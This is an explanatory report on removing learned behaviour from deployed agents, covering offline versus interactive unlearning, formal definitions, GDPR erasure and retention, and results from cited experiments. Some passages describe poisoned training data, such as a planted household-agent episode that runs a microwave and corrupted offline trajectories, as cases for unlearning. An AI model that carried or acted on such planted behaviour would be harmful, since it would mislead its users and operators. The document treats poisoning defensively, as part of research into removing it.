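# Unlearning from Stored Rollouts or Through Live Interaction: Removing Learned Behaviour from Deployed Agents

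## Background: policies, rollouts and unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that some part of its training data no longer affects it. Most of the research deals with models that label images or produce text. Agents are a harder case because they act, meet the consequences and act again. To remove a learned behaviour from an agent, engineers can compute the change from recordings of what it did, or let it act again and train it on what happens.

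Suppose a company trains a delivery robot on ten thousand recorded trips along city pavements. In a few hundred of those trips, all from one district, the human operator took shortcuts through the cycle lane. The parcels arrived early, so nothing in the data marks these trips as bad. The trained robot now swings into cycle lanes even on streets where no operator did. By the time complaints come in, the robots are already with customers. The company still has the recordings, but it has no test street and no simulator it trusts.

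The case is invented, but its parts are real. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) acknowledges data and equipment from Coco Robotics, a delivery company. Oberoi (2026), in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers' hands and face data*, describes two proposed class actions, one of which names Coco as a defendant. The plaintiffs allege that delivery robots scanned customers' faces and hands and that the companies kept the scans to train AI. Both companies deny it. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulate a delivery robot that several people correct in turn. The operator then has to undo what one of them taught it, because that person may have withdrawn consent, moved out or been wrong.

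### The parts of an agent

A robot's policy is the trained function that chooses its next action. The environment is whatever the policy acts on and gets observations and rewards from, which for this robot is the street and everyone in it. A state is the full situation at one moment. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, the state consists of the positions of the robot, object and goal, the action is a velocity, and an episode (one attempt at the task) lasts 150 steps.

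A real robot never sees the full state. It gets observations, such as camera images, and often has to rely on its memory of earlier ones. The same is true of agents built on language models, so Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, define the policy as a probability distribution over the next action, given all observations and actions so far. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simple example, a text adventure in which the agent outputs "go south" and the game returns "You are in front of a garden".

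After an action the environment may also return a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The record of one episode, with everything in order, is a rollout, or trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …)

Here s, a and r stand for state, action and reward, and the subscript counts time steps. To score a whole rollout, researchers add up its rewards but give later ones less weight. The sum is the discounted return:

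R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the robot earns 10 for a delivery and nothing before it. A delivery after 30 steps on the pavement has a return of 10 × 0.95³⁰, or about 2.1. Using the cycle lane cuts the trip to 20 steps and raises the return to about 3.6. Return is the only measure in the data, and it is higher for the bad habit. Shi and Wang describe the same problem with a household agent. Someone has planted a training episode in which the agent puts an alarm clock on a desk, as asked, but also runs a microwave on the way. Because the task succeeds, the whole episode, including the microwave step, earns a positive reward.

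A value function estimates return in advance. Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Counting steps from the corner where the two routes part, Q is about 3.6 for turning into the cycle lane and 2.1 for staying on the pavement. Values at neighbouring steps are tied together:

Q(s,a) = r + γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

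where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy picks there, and E denotes an average over what might happen. This equation gives one common way of estimating values from recordings. A single recorded step contains s, a, r and s′. The policy supplies a′, and a training program can then adjust Q until the two sides agree, without a robot moving anywhere.

### Learning from a fixed dataset, and by trial and error

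The simplest way to use a fixed dataset is behaviour cloning. The network predicts an action from each recorded observation, and training adjusts its weights until the prediction is close to what the demonstrator did. Behaviour cloning ignores reward and copies good and bad behaviour alike. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns from varied demonstrations to hand over a knife both handle-first and blade-first.

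Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded steps and their rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the learner's task as producing the best policy it can from a static set of these steps, without collecting more. The aim is still a high return when the policy runs.

Training by trial and error is a loop. The current policy runs for some episodes. For each action, the program adds up the discounted rewards that followed and compares the sum with a baseline, such as the batch average. It then makes actions that did better than the baseline more likely and the others less likely, and runs the updated policy. *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that accelerates at a red light, receives a penalty and learns not to do so. It contrasts this with a hospital that wants a system to recommend treatments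 but cannot let it experiment on patients. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fixed dataset as attractive whenever exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible.

One formula, which Levine and colleagues use to define the distribution of trajectories, makes the difference between the two kinds of training exact. The probability that a policy π produces a given rollout is

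p(τ) = d₀(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

The term d₀ is the probability of the starting state, and Π is the product over all steps. The company has the policy π, so it can feed any state into the old or changed version and see what each would do. P, the probability of the next state given the present state and action, is a property of the street. The recordings contain samples of P only for actions somebody took in situations somebody reached. When the changed robot drives again, it collects new samples of P for the actions it now takes.

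### Unlearning and the retrained reference

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", gives the formal definition. A training dataset D is divided into the forget set F, which is the data whose effect is to be removed, and the retain set R, which is everything else. An unlearning procedure takes the model trained on D, together with F, and returns a changed model. The procedure is exact if the changed model has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch on R alone.

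The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. Two runs on the same retain set, with different starting weights and a different order of examples, end in two slightly different robots, and neither is more correct than the other. Approximate unlearning relaxes the demand. It fixes some measure of distance between the two distributions, either in the weights or in the behaviour, and asks that the distance stay within a tolerance. A popular version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one person's data can affect a result. For every set S of possible outcomes it requires

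Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. With ε and δ both at zero, the definition is exact again.

The retrained reference is a policy trained from scratch on the retain set. It is the standard for deletion because data cannot have influenced a model that was never trained on it. The reference also determines how much behaviour should change. If the retain set includes trips in which roadworks blocked the pavement and the operator rightly used the cycle lane, a robot trained only on this set will sometimes enter the lane too. An unlearned robot that never does so fails to match the reference. Many engineers want to remove the habit entirely, whatever a retrained robot would do, and they also call this unlearning.

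Unlearning in an agent also requires deciding what counts as one item of data. Gong and colleagues delete whole trajectories. In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) remove an entire environment, such as one user of a recommendation system with all of that user's history. Shi and Wang argue that, for the agents they study, the item should be no smaller than a trajectory. Running a microwave is a useful action, and an agent that forgot how would fail at ordinary chores. The delivery robot has to enter cycle lanes in order to cross them.

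*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) calls full retraining the most straightforward exact method. Makers avoid it mainly because of its cost. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) points out that this cost recurs with every request, so a company that receives one deletion request a week would have to retrain from scratch every week. Retraining also requires the original dataset, which the holder of a finished policy may not have. Wang and colleagues add that discarding the bad demonstrations also loses whatever those demonstrations taught about the task in general. For example, the operator who cut through the cycle lane was also showing the robot how to climb a kerb and find a door.

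Methods that need less compute therefore edit the deployed policy. Offline unlearning computes the edit from existing rollouts. Interactive unlearning runs the policy again and trains it on the new rollouts.

Retraining may require live interaction or only stored data, depending on how the robot first learned. If it learned from a fixed dataset, the company can build the retrained reference from recordings alone. If it learned by trial and error, repeating its training means putting it back on the street. The old recordings may then be a poor substitute, because what the robot had already learned partly determined which situations they contain. Pathak and Krishna therefore aim for the counterfactual policy, the one that would exist if the removed person had never taken part.

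### Offline is not the same as off-policy

The terms "offline or interactive" and "off-policy or on-policy" sound alike and are often confused. The first pair describes whether the environment responds while the policy is changing. The second describes whether the data come from the current version of the policy or from another source, including an older version of the policy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call the two distinctions related but not identical.

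A rollout can become off-policy without changing. In the notation of *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), a rollout that the policy produces in training round k is on-policy if the program uses it in round k, and off-policy if the program uses it again later, because training has changed the policy by then.

The confusion has an understandable origin. Off-policy algorithms can learn from other people's data, so they look as if they could do without an environment. Levine and colleagues note that most of them keep collecting new data all the same. Typically the agent adds its latest experience to a growing store and trains on a mixture of old and new. All four combinations of the two distinctions occur:

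| | Data from another policy or an older version | Data from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| **No environment responds** | A robot copies recorded delivery trips | A language model writes one-turn answers and a program grades them |
| **An environment responds** | A random policy explores a street and the robot trains on the result | The robot drives, trains on its own trips and drives again |

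One of the methods that Ye and colleagues propose belongs in the lower left cell. The agent chooses actions uniformly at random in the environment it is supposed to forget, and this experience is then used to change its trained policy. The procedure is interactive, though the data are off-policy. For environments that are no longer accessible, Ye and colleagues suggest that the agent's owner keep the old experience, sorted by environment, and use that instead.

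The upper right cell is unusual, and it exists because of language models. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The next state is the old text with the token added. The factor P in the formula for p(τ) is therefore trivial, because appending a token is deterministic and involves no outside environment. This lets the maker generate fresh on-policy answers on its own computers. It needs a way to grade them, but no environment that responds to them. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training as a decision problem with a single step, which ends when the model has given its response.

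P matters again once the same model has to act over several steps. An agent that outputs "go south" cannot choose its next action until it receives a description of the garden there. If an agent clicks on a product in a web shop, the next page has to come from the shop or from a program that imitates one. Shi and Wang sample their fresh rollouts in two such programs, a simulated household and a simulated shop. Collecting new on-policy data for a multi-step agent therefore requires access to an environment.

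The maker of the delivery robot has no such package. It has the old policy and a record of what happened on the street when that policy's teachers acted. The edit is meant to make the robot act differently at certain corners, and the record may or may not show what happens after those corners. How much of the missing driving can recordings replace, and which parts can they not replace? Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and it comes from simulated control agents, robot policies and language-model agents.

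## What access remains after deployment, and the case for using recordings

After release, a developer may have any of four kinds of access to an agent's environment. They differ mainly in who chooses the actions.

With live interaction, engineers can run any version of the policy in the real environment and train it on what happens. In the formula for p(τ), they choose π and get new samples from P. A simulator or resettable copy replaces P with a program or a duplicate, which may be wrong in places but lets engineers return to the same starting state and try something else. New recordings from normal use come from the real P, but they cover only the actions that the released policy and its users take. Engineers cannot make the agent turn left at a particular corner to see what follows. With only stored rollouts, they get no new samples.

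| Access | Who chooses the actions | Can engineers repeat a situation? | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live interaction | Any policy the engineers want to try | Only if it comes up again | Edited robots drive on real streets |
| Simulator or resettable copy | Any policy the engineers want to try | Yes | Edited robots drive on a model street |
| New recordings from normal use | The released policy and its users | No | Customers' robots upload their trips |
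| Stored rollouts only | Nobody, since the actions are past | No | The company has its ten thousand old trips |

The boundary between using recordings and live interaction is not sharp. If the company trains on uploaded trips, ships the new version and waits for the next uploads, it has a slow form of live interaction in which each version is tested on customers' pavements. Pathak and Krishna's simulated robot learns this way. One person watches it for ten episodes and corrects it, a program trains the policy for 200 steps on a mixture of new and old data, and the next person gets the updated robot. One way to remove a person's influence from such a robot is to continue training without them and hope that other people's corrections remove the habit.

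### The argument, premise by premise

The case for offline unlearning rests on five premises:

1. The need to remove something arises after release.
2. By then the environment is closed, has changed, or is too dangerous or costly to act in.
3. The developer kept usable recordings.
4. The recordings suffice for a good update.
5. The developer can check the result.

Interactive unlearning is impossible when the removal request comes late and the environment can no longer be reached. Offline unlearning then works only if the recordings exist, contain enough information, and make it possible to check the result. Whether they contain enough depends on which situations they cover and how much the removed data shaped the remaining recordings. Checking an agent without running it is a separate problem. The premises about timing, access and record-keeping can be tested on ordinary cases.

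The need to remove learned behaviour usually arises late. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), people who consented to the use of their data can withdraw that consent at any time. Gong and colleagues also cite poisoned trajectories and trajectories without a clear copyright source, and a developer may well discover either only after training. A recurring fault is a weaker example of a late need, because tests before release can catch it while the training environment is still running.

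The GDPR also sets deadlines. Where the right to erasure applies, a company must erase personal data "without undue delay" and tell the person within one month what it has done. It may take two further months if requests are complex or numerous. So the company has to regain access to the environment within about three months at most. A company that dismantled its test street two years ago could rebuild it, but probably not in that time.

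### Four environments after release

In a hospital, the objection to experimenting on patients is even stronger for unlearning than for training. Ordinary trial and error aims at better treatment, whereas the random-action method of Ye and colleagues goes on to train the policy to earn less reward. Live interaction cannot be used, because patients would get random treatments and then deliberately worse ones. New recordings do keep arriving, however, because doctors continue to treat people.

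In a private home, someone who no longer wants the robot to learn from them is unlikely to let it back in to collect more data, so the request for removal also ends access to the environment. The other residents may be willing to help, but, as Pathak and Krishna point out, an operator cannot ask them to repeat weeks of corrections. In the simulation, three scripted users each have four sessions of ten episodes, so a rerun without one of them takes 80 supervised episodes, which a real family would object to repeating.

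The case for using recordings is less clear when an agent's actions are irreversible. Suppose an accounting agent pays invoices and emails suppliers through a customer's software, and has learned to pay twice whenever a reminder arrives. Removing the habit live would take many episodes, and in the early ones the agent would still send money that the customer might not get back. But software, unlike a ward or a family, is easy to copy, and in a test copy the payment button can return a confirmation without moving any money. The copy lacks the people the agent deals with, such as the supplier who answers an email or the bank clerk who queries a transfer, so while it would probably be enough for removing the double payments, it would not be enough for correcting a fault in how the agent negotiates with suppliers.

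A website that has changed is a different case, because it may still be open to anyone. CNIL's *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024), guidance from the French data protection authority, uses the term "data drift" for a gap between the training data and the conditions of use. Its examples include a replacement sensor with slightly different calibration, and a system that could no longer detect faces once people wore masks in the Covid-19 pandemic. A redesigned web shop creates the same gap for a shopping agent. Nobody can collect new rollouts on the old site, but the agent will run on the new one. To repair a bad habit, engineers do better to train on the new site than to unlearn offline from recordings of the old one. For deletion, where the aim is to match a retrained reference, the old recordings are the right material for offline unlearning, because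 the reference trains on them too.

Developers sometimes close an environment themselves. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports one such decision, made after a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes sandboxed environments for models during research.

### When a faithful simulator exists

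The case for using recordings is much weaker when the developer has a good simulator. Pathak and Krishna simulate both the robot's surroundings and the people in them, so they can rerun their whole deployment without the removed user, keeping the same random numbers for every other session. This gives them the counterfactual policy directly, with no need to approximate it from a log. In such a simulator, bad actions harm nobody and failed attempts use only compute, so recordings at most save time.

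A faithful simulator has to be accurate in the situations the changed policy will encounter, which may differ from those the old policy encountered. A simulated street with accurate kerbs and crudely modelled pedestrians would be good enough for teaching a robot to climb kerbs, but poor for teaching it to stay on a crowded pavement, which is what the delivery company wants.

Most tests of offline unlearning for control agents take place in settings where it isn't needed, because the environment is still available. Gong and colleagues, for example, run the edited agents on three standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, to see how well they still perform. This is reasonable, since an experimenter needs some environment in which to measure the outcome. But it means that the evidence on how well the method works comes from settings where the second premise is false.

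A simulator can also contain information that the agent is supposed to forget. A 3D scan of somebody's flat, for example, is data about that person. If a company trained its simulator on rollouts that are now in the forget set, those rollouts still influence the simulator, and an agent that practises there may relearn some of what was removed.

### What the developer must have kept

Ye and colleagues foresaw that environments might become inaccessible, so they proposed storing old experience with a label for the environment it came from. Training requires these labels because the objective pushes the estimated value down for samples from the environment the agent is to forget and holds it where it was for all other samples.

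Ye and colleagues propose using stored samples in place of live interaction for both of their methods. Gong and colleagues call one of these methods, environment poisoning, infeasible offline. Environment poisoning alters how the environment responds and then trains the agent in the altered version. The objection seems right for the method as Ye and colleagues describe it, because a recording shows only how the unaltered environment responded.

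Besides the rollouts to be forgotten, a developer needs the policy's weights and the retain set, because the procedure that Gong and colleagues define takes the trained agent, the full training dataset and the forget set. A clinic that rents an agent over the internet has no weights to edit and must ask the vendor. Having the value function also helps, because the method works on it. But an agent can often act without its value function, so a company may have discarded it and kept only the policy.

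The retain set preserves the rest of the agent's behaviour during unlearning, but not every method requires one. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board that does not necessarily reflect the board's position, describes a method that needs only the trained model and the examples a person submits with their request. The method trains the model to misclassify those examples. It is less practical for agents than for photographs, because a person may well have a copy of the photograph, but a customer who asks for removal has no copy of the rollouts. As Ye and colleagues point out, the owner of an environment cannot specify which samples to remove, because the samples are on the agent's side.

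Developers are most likely to lack the labels, and without them the recordings may be unusable. Pathak and Krishna's log includes the name of the person who made each correction and the time, along with the robot's own action, the random seed, the number of training steps and a copy of the policy before each update. An operator with this log can find one user's data immediately. But if a passer-by asks the delivery company to remove every trip in which she appears, the company has no labels linking those trips to her. It could search the footage with face recognition, but that would mean processing biometric data about everyone else on the pavement, which Article 9 of the European Union regulation prohibits unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

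Good privacy practice can also make recordings less usable. The CNIL suggests that where storing data is problematic, a developer may keep only the features that a program extracted from it and delete the source. For a robot, this could mean keeping only a list of numbers for each camera image. If unlearning changes the network layers that produced those numbers, they no longer match what the new network would compute, and the developer can't recompute them because the images are gone.

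Of the four cases, the hospital is the most likely to have a long archive, since it keeps treatment records for other reasons. But these records may show what the doctor prescribed, not what the policy recommended. The home is the least likely to have an archive, because a cautious company would never have uploaded the video.

### The log is itself personal data

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to someone who can be identified, even indirectly, for example from location data. Camera footage from a pavement, a patient's treatment history and a customer's clicks in an online shop can all qualify. Article 17 gives people a right to have such data erased on several grounds, for instance if they withdraw the consent on which its use depended or if the company no longer needs it. In Shrishak's view, erasure from an AI system means deleting both the data and its influence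 on the trained model. Gong and colleagues consider it uncertain whether approximate unlearning would satisfy the law.

The two parts conflict. Most offline methods need the forget set as an input. If the company deletes the rollouts on the day of the request, it can no longer compute the edit and has to retrain on the remaining data. If it edits the policy first, it continues processing the data of someone who has just told it to stop, because the legal definition of processing includes any use. The regulation does not address the order. A sensible reading is that the edit is part of carrying out the erasure, so the company should make it promptly and delete the rollouts straight afterwards.

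A harder problem is that a company may have to stop keeping identifiable data before anyone makes a request. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, it may keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long should personal data be held* adds that the GDPR sets no specific periods, but that data must not be kept once its purpose has ceased. The regulation's preamble, reproduced in gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 64 Identity Verification*, says that a company should not keep personal data solely to be able to react to potential requests, which would include requests for removal. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* applies the same idea to AI in France, saying that a company that cannot identify the people in its training data need not keep the data to respond to their requests.

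So a company needs some other reason to keep the log, and maintenance is the most promising. Under the CNIL's guidance on data management, developers should in principle delete training data once they no longer need it for daily work, but they may keep it for later performance checks and improvements. Longer storage may be justified where a drop in performance could seriously affect people, or where the safety of a product is at stake. The developer must then keep only what is necessary, separate it from the other training data and restrict who can open it. Storage can last from a few months to several years, but not indefinitely. A company could reasonably claim this exception for a robot that drives among pedestrians, but would have a much weaker case for an agent that recommends films.

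After the edit, the developer must also delete the forget set and its copies. EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) covers how organisations handle erasure requests. IAPP's *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop* quotes the EDPB report's findings that organisations have difficulty setting retention periods and deleting data from back-ups, and that some use inefficient anonymisation techniques instead of deleting. Saved policies in an agent's log are another kind of copy. If the developer saved the policy before every update, as Pathak and Krishna do, then every version saved after the person's first session has learned from that person. If the developer deleted the rollouts but kept those versions, it would still hold policies influenced by that person's data.

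Deletion also gives the company only one attempt, because if a better test later finds traces of the person in the edited policy, the rollouts it could have used for a second edit no longer exist. This is a problem mainly for personal data. A company that has removed a poisoned episode or a fault can often keep the rollouts and try again.

Shrishak describes a way to depend less on the log. The developer trains the model with differential privacy and deletes each person's data on request without changing the model. Once enough requests have accumulated, the developer retires the model and trains a new one on the remaining data. This suits a policy that learned from a fixed dataset, but an agent that learned by trial and error would need access to its environment again, which isn't possible in the hospital or the private home.

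## Four meanings of "unlearned"

Whether recordings are enough depends on what the removal has to achieve. The delivery company may want a robot that retains nothing learned from one district's trips, or it may only want its robots to stay out of the cycle lanes. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) argues that removing a bias, undoing the effect of mislabelled data and protecting a person's privacy each need their own definition and measure of forgetting. Work on agents has produced at least four definitions, which differ even in what someone requesting removal has to specify.

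| Target | The request names | What the delivery robot must do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Recorded episodes | Drive as if it had trained only on the other trips |
| Deterioration | An environment, or the states in some episodes | Drive badly in that district and normally elsewhere |
| Non-reproduction | A sequence of actions | Deliver parcels without repeating a recorded trip step for step |
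| Repair | A fault | Deliver parcels without using the cycle lane as a shortcut |

### What each target requires

Deletion means matching the retrained reference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, write the reference for a robot policy as

π* = T(R)

where T is the training procedure and R is the retain set. An edited policy π′ succeeds if it is close to π*, however well or badly π* does the task. "Close" means no further from π* than retrained policies are from one another. Li and colleagues also require that a test for traces of the forget set find no more in π′ than in π*.

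Deterioration is the definition that Ye and colleagues chose for forgetting an environment: the agent should do badly there. They compare it to a person who knows a place and finds things in it quickly, but who struggles to find them after forgetting it. Formally, they look for a policy π′ that makes

‖Q_π′(s)‖∞ as small as possible for states s in the forgotten environment

‖Q_π′(s) − Q_π(s)‖∞ as small as possible for all other states

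Here Q(s) is the list of values of every action available in s, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value in that list. If rewards are positive, a small norm means a poor agent. If they are negative, the formula no longer matches the verbal definition, because a bad agent's values are far below zero and its norm is therefore large. In Ye and colleagues' grid world, a simple navigation task, the agent's average return in the forgotten grid fell from −44 to −273.5, and its route lengthened from about 19 steps to 56. They count this as successful unlearning, which fits their verbal definition better than their formula.

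For non-reproduction, Shi and Wang require that the agent never again produce the recorded trajectory when it attempts the same task, and that its success rate hold up on that task and on all others. Their strictest measure is Exact Match:

EM(τ′, τᶠ) = 1 if τ′ and τᶠ contain the same actions in the same order, and 0 otherwise

where τᶠ is the recorded trajectory and τ′ is a new one. They average the score over five new trajectories per task. It needs a baseline, because agents vary from run to run. On cleaning tasks in the simulated household, the agent repeated the recorded actions in only 33.9% of attempts before any unlearning. Exact Match is also easy to satisfy. An agent that opens a drawer and then runs the microwave scores 0, although it has kept the planted step. Shi and Wang therefore have a language model rate how similar the two trajectories are. After unlearning with their own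 method, Exact Match on the cleaning tasks was down to 1.4%, but the similarity rating had fallen only from 83.0% to 60.5%.

Repair starts from a fault. Wang and colleagues sort the ways of doing a task into modes, such as passing a knife handle-first or blade-first, and call the set of acceptable modes S. A rollout counts as a success only if the robot completes the task in an acceptable mode, so the quantity to raise is

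SR(π′) = Pr[task completed and mode in S], over rollouts that π′ produces

Wang and colleagues also train a policy on the acceptable demonstrations alone, but only as a benchmark for their edit. An edited robot that outperformed this benchmark would be a better repair, but would fail the deletion standard because it did not match it.

### Cases that separate them

When Ye and colleagues retrained agents from scratch without the forgotten environment, the agents still did almost as well there as before in all three main tasks. The agents had learned in other environments to avoid obstacles and reach the target quickly, and these skills carried over. Ye and colleagues conclude that plain retraining fails to unlearn. By the deletion standard, however, the retrained agent is correct by definition, and the agents that wander for 56 steps have lost more ability than they should have. Ye and colleagues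 acknowledge that their definition of unlearning may not match the usual one.

One argument for overshooting is privacy. An attacker who watches a robot move around a flat might work out the floor plan, and a robot that moves almost at random reveals less. In the grid world, an attack of this kind recovered 50% of the forgotten grid before unlearning and 20% afterwards. Whether 20% is low enough depends on how much the same attack recovers from an agent that never visited the grid, since a competent agent also reveals some of the layout by avoiding obstacles. Poor performance can also reveal information. If a robot drives well everywhere except on one street, an observer can guess that the street's owner asked for removal. Ye and colleagues reply that their methods make the agent's actions partly random. That would make the street's layout harder to reconstruct, but it would not hide that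 the robot drives differently there.

Deterioration also has no natural stopping point. In a simulated film recommender, Ye and colleagues' two methods cut accuracy for the departing user from 92% to 69% and 64%. A recommender never trained on this user's data would still be right some of the time, and only a comparison with such a system could show which figure is closer to the accuracy that unlearning should produce. In a simulated aircraft-landing task, collisions tripled under both methods. A hospital or a delivery company could hardly accept this, because its agent will keep operating in the environment it has supposedly forgotten.

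A repaired policy may still carry traces of the data that caused the fault. Li and colleagues trained a robot arm to move a cup, using 130 demonstrations, of which 30 taught it to let go at the wrong point and topple the target. The resulting policy succeeded in 5 of 20 trials. After an edit that steered it toward the good demonstrations, it succeeded in 18, against 20 for a retrained policy. They then ran a membership inference test, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether given data helped to train it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The edited and unedited policies both scored 1.000, while the retrained policies averaged 0.639. The edit would satisfy an operator who wanted the cup upright, but not a person who had recorded the 30 demonstrations and withdrawn consent for their use.

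Traces can also survive in behaviour if the behaviour isn't a fault. One of the scripted users in Pathak and Krishna's simulation teaches the robot both to put objects down outside the goal and to prefer one of two gaps in a wall. When the other users kept correcting the robot, the bad placement in the delivery task faded to the level of a robot that had never interacted with this user. But where everyone else preferred the other gap, about 15% of the gap preference remained after eight rounds of further training. Either gap leads to the goal, so a measure of task success would not have detected this. In the arm task, the repair went past the deletion standard. After two rounds, the robot misplaced the object in 7% of episodes, compared with 15% for the robot that had never interacted with the harmful user.

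Correct deletion can also lower task success, as Li and colleagues point out. If a robot retrained without the cycle-lane trips gets stuck at certain kerbs, a correctly unlearned robot gets stuck there too. Shi and Wang's results suggest how much forgetting a successful example might lower success. They divided 650 cleaning tasks by whether the trajectory to be forgotten had completed the task. After unlearning, success fell from 100% to 92.94% on the tasks it had completed and rose from 0% to 40% on those it had failed. But the starting figures are partly an artefact of sorting the tasks by the outcome of one recorded attempt. An unchanged agent that tried again would probably also fail some of the first group and complete some of the second.

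An agent can also satisfy deletion but fail non-reproduction. Many household chores have one obvious sequence of steps, and an agent that never saw the recorded trajectory may well find that sequence for itself. It would then match the retrained reference but fail on Exact Match. Conversely, an agent that can no longer do anything reproduces nothing. Shi and Wang reduced Exact Match on the cleaning tasks to 0.2% with gradient ascent, which trains the agent to fit the recorded episodes worse, but success fell from 91.5% to 0.9%. This is why their definition also requires preserving success.

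### A method that states one target and trains for another

TrajDeleter, the method of Gong and colleagues, mixes two of these targets. In the formal problem statement, the unlearned agent should behave like one trained on the dataset without the forget set F, which is deletion. The main training step instead looks for a policy π′ that maximises

E over s in R of Q(s, π′(s)) − λ · E over s in F of Q(s, π′(s))

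The first term favours a high expected return in the retained states, the second favours a low one in the forgotten states, and λ sets the weight between them. This is close to deterioration, and Gong and colleagues say they adapted the definition from Ye and colleagues. They justify it by arguing that an agent performs well in states it knows from training and tends to choose worse actions in unfamiliar ones.

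That is plausible if the forgotten states are unlike anything in the retain set, but much less so in Gong and colleagues' experiments. They used 1% or 5% of the trajectories as the forget set and made sure that the same policy had collected both the forget and retain sets. A simulated robot that hops forward passes through much the same positions in every episode. An agent retrained on the remaining trajectories has therefore seen states very similar to the forgotten ones, and there is little reason for it to act badly in them.

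The results are mixed. On average, the unlearned agents' returns differed from those of retrained agents by 2.2%, 0.9% and 1.6% on the three tasks. These small differences suggest that the agents did not deteriorate much in practice, probably because training on the retained states counteracted the push in the other direction. To check for forgetting, Gong and colleagues use an auditor that tests whether the values along a trajectory have moved away from those of agents known to have trained on it. This does not show whether the values now match those of a retrained agent. For one of the six training algorithms, on the hopping task, the auditor still flagged 7.2% and 9.8% of the forgotten trajectories in retrained agents, which had never seen them. After TrajDeleter it flagged none. An agent that matched the retrained ones should have produced about as many false alarms as they did, so the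 zeros suggest that TrajDeleter moved the values too far.

In their poisoning experiment, the substitution does no visible harm. Corrupted actions in a small share of the trajectories cut returns on the hopping task by 37% on average, and unlearning those trajectories brought returns back to within 0.1% of an agent trained on clean data. Because that reference agent performs well, deletion and repair have the same result here. Lowering value on the forget set is therefore a reasonable shortcut for a poisoned dataset. A developer who uses it to remove a person's ordinary, competent trips should compare the result with a retrained policy before calling it deletion, at least on a smaller model where retraining is practical.

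### Which targets recordings can serve

Deletion is the meaning best suited to recordings, because its definition involves only a dataset and a training procedure. The delivery company can build π* from its recorded trips, show recorded camera images to π* and π′, and compare what they do. The definition is harder to apply when people collected the data interactively, as in Pathak and Krishna's simulation. A policy retrained on the remaining log then differs from the counterfactual policy, because the departing user influenced what the others recorded. Recordings are enough to build only the retrained policy.

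Offline training can partly achieve deterioration. It can lower the estimated value of recorded states, but the goal is bad performance, and the estimate can fall without the agent driving any worse.

For non-reproduction, recordings settle more than one might expect. In the formula for p(τ), the starting probability d₀ and the environment's responses P are the same before and after the edit, so they cancel when one divides the new probability of a recorded trajectory by the old:

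p′(τ) / p(τ) = Πₜ π′(aₜ|sₜ) / Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ)

For a language-model agent, the history of observations and actions takes the place of s. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the two policies and the recording, so a developer can compute exactly how much less likely the agent has become to repeat that episode. But the lost probability has moved to other trajectories, and the recordings may not show whether any of them finishes the task or runs the microwave at a different moment.

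Repair depends on the same missing information, since SR(π′) is a probability over rollouts that only the edited policy can produce. Offline comparisons can miss a repair almost completely. In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, with a larger pretrained robot model, further training on the good demonstrations raised success from 2 of 20 trials to 18, but at recorded states the policy's actions had moved toward those of the retrained policy by only 4.6%. Too few live trials can also mislead. Before this training, the robot placed the cup correctly from two of the twenty starting positions, so a test limited to those two would have found no fault.

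Deletion is also a claim about behaviour, because saying that π′ matches π* means that the two robots would behave alike on the street, but it can be established without running either robot. If two policies give the same action probabilities in every state, every rollout is equally likely under both, because d₀ and P don't depend on the policy. This holds even if P is unknown. Retraining on R guarantees the match through the procedure itself, before anyone runs the robot.

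This reply covers exact deletion but only part of approximate deletion. An edited policy may agree closely with π* at recorded states but differ from it at a corner that no recording shows, and after one different turn the two robots face different situations. So a company that edits its robot has evidence of deletion only for the places its recordings cover. Elsewhere, it has to rely on the edit generalising as retraining would. Even a perfect match with π* would not show that the robot is fit to drive, because π* itself may drive badly.

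## Lowering estimated value, with a dataset or with the environment

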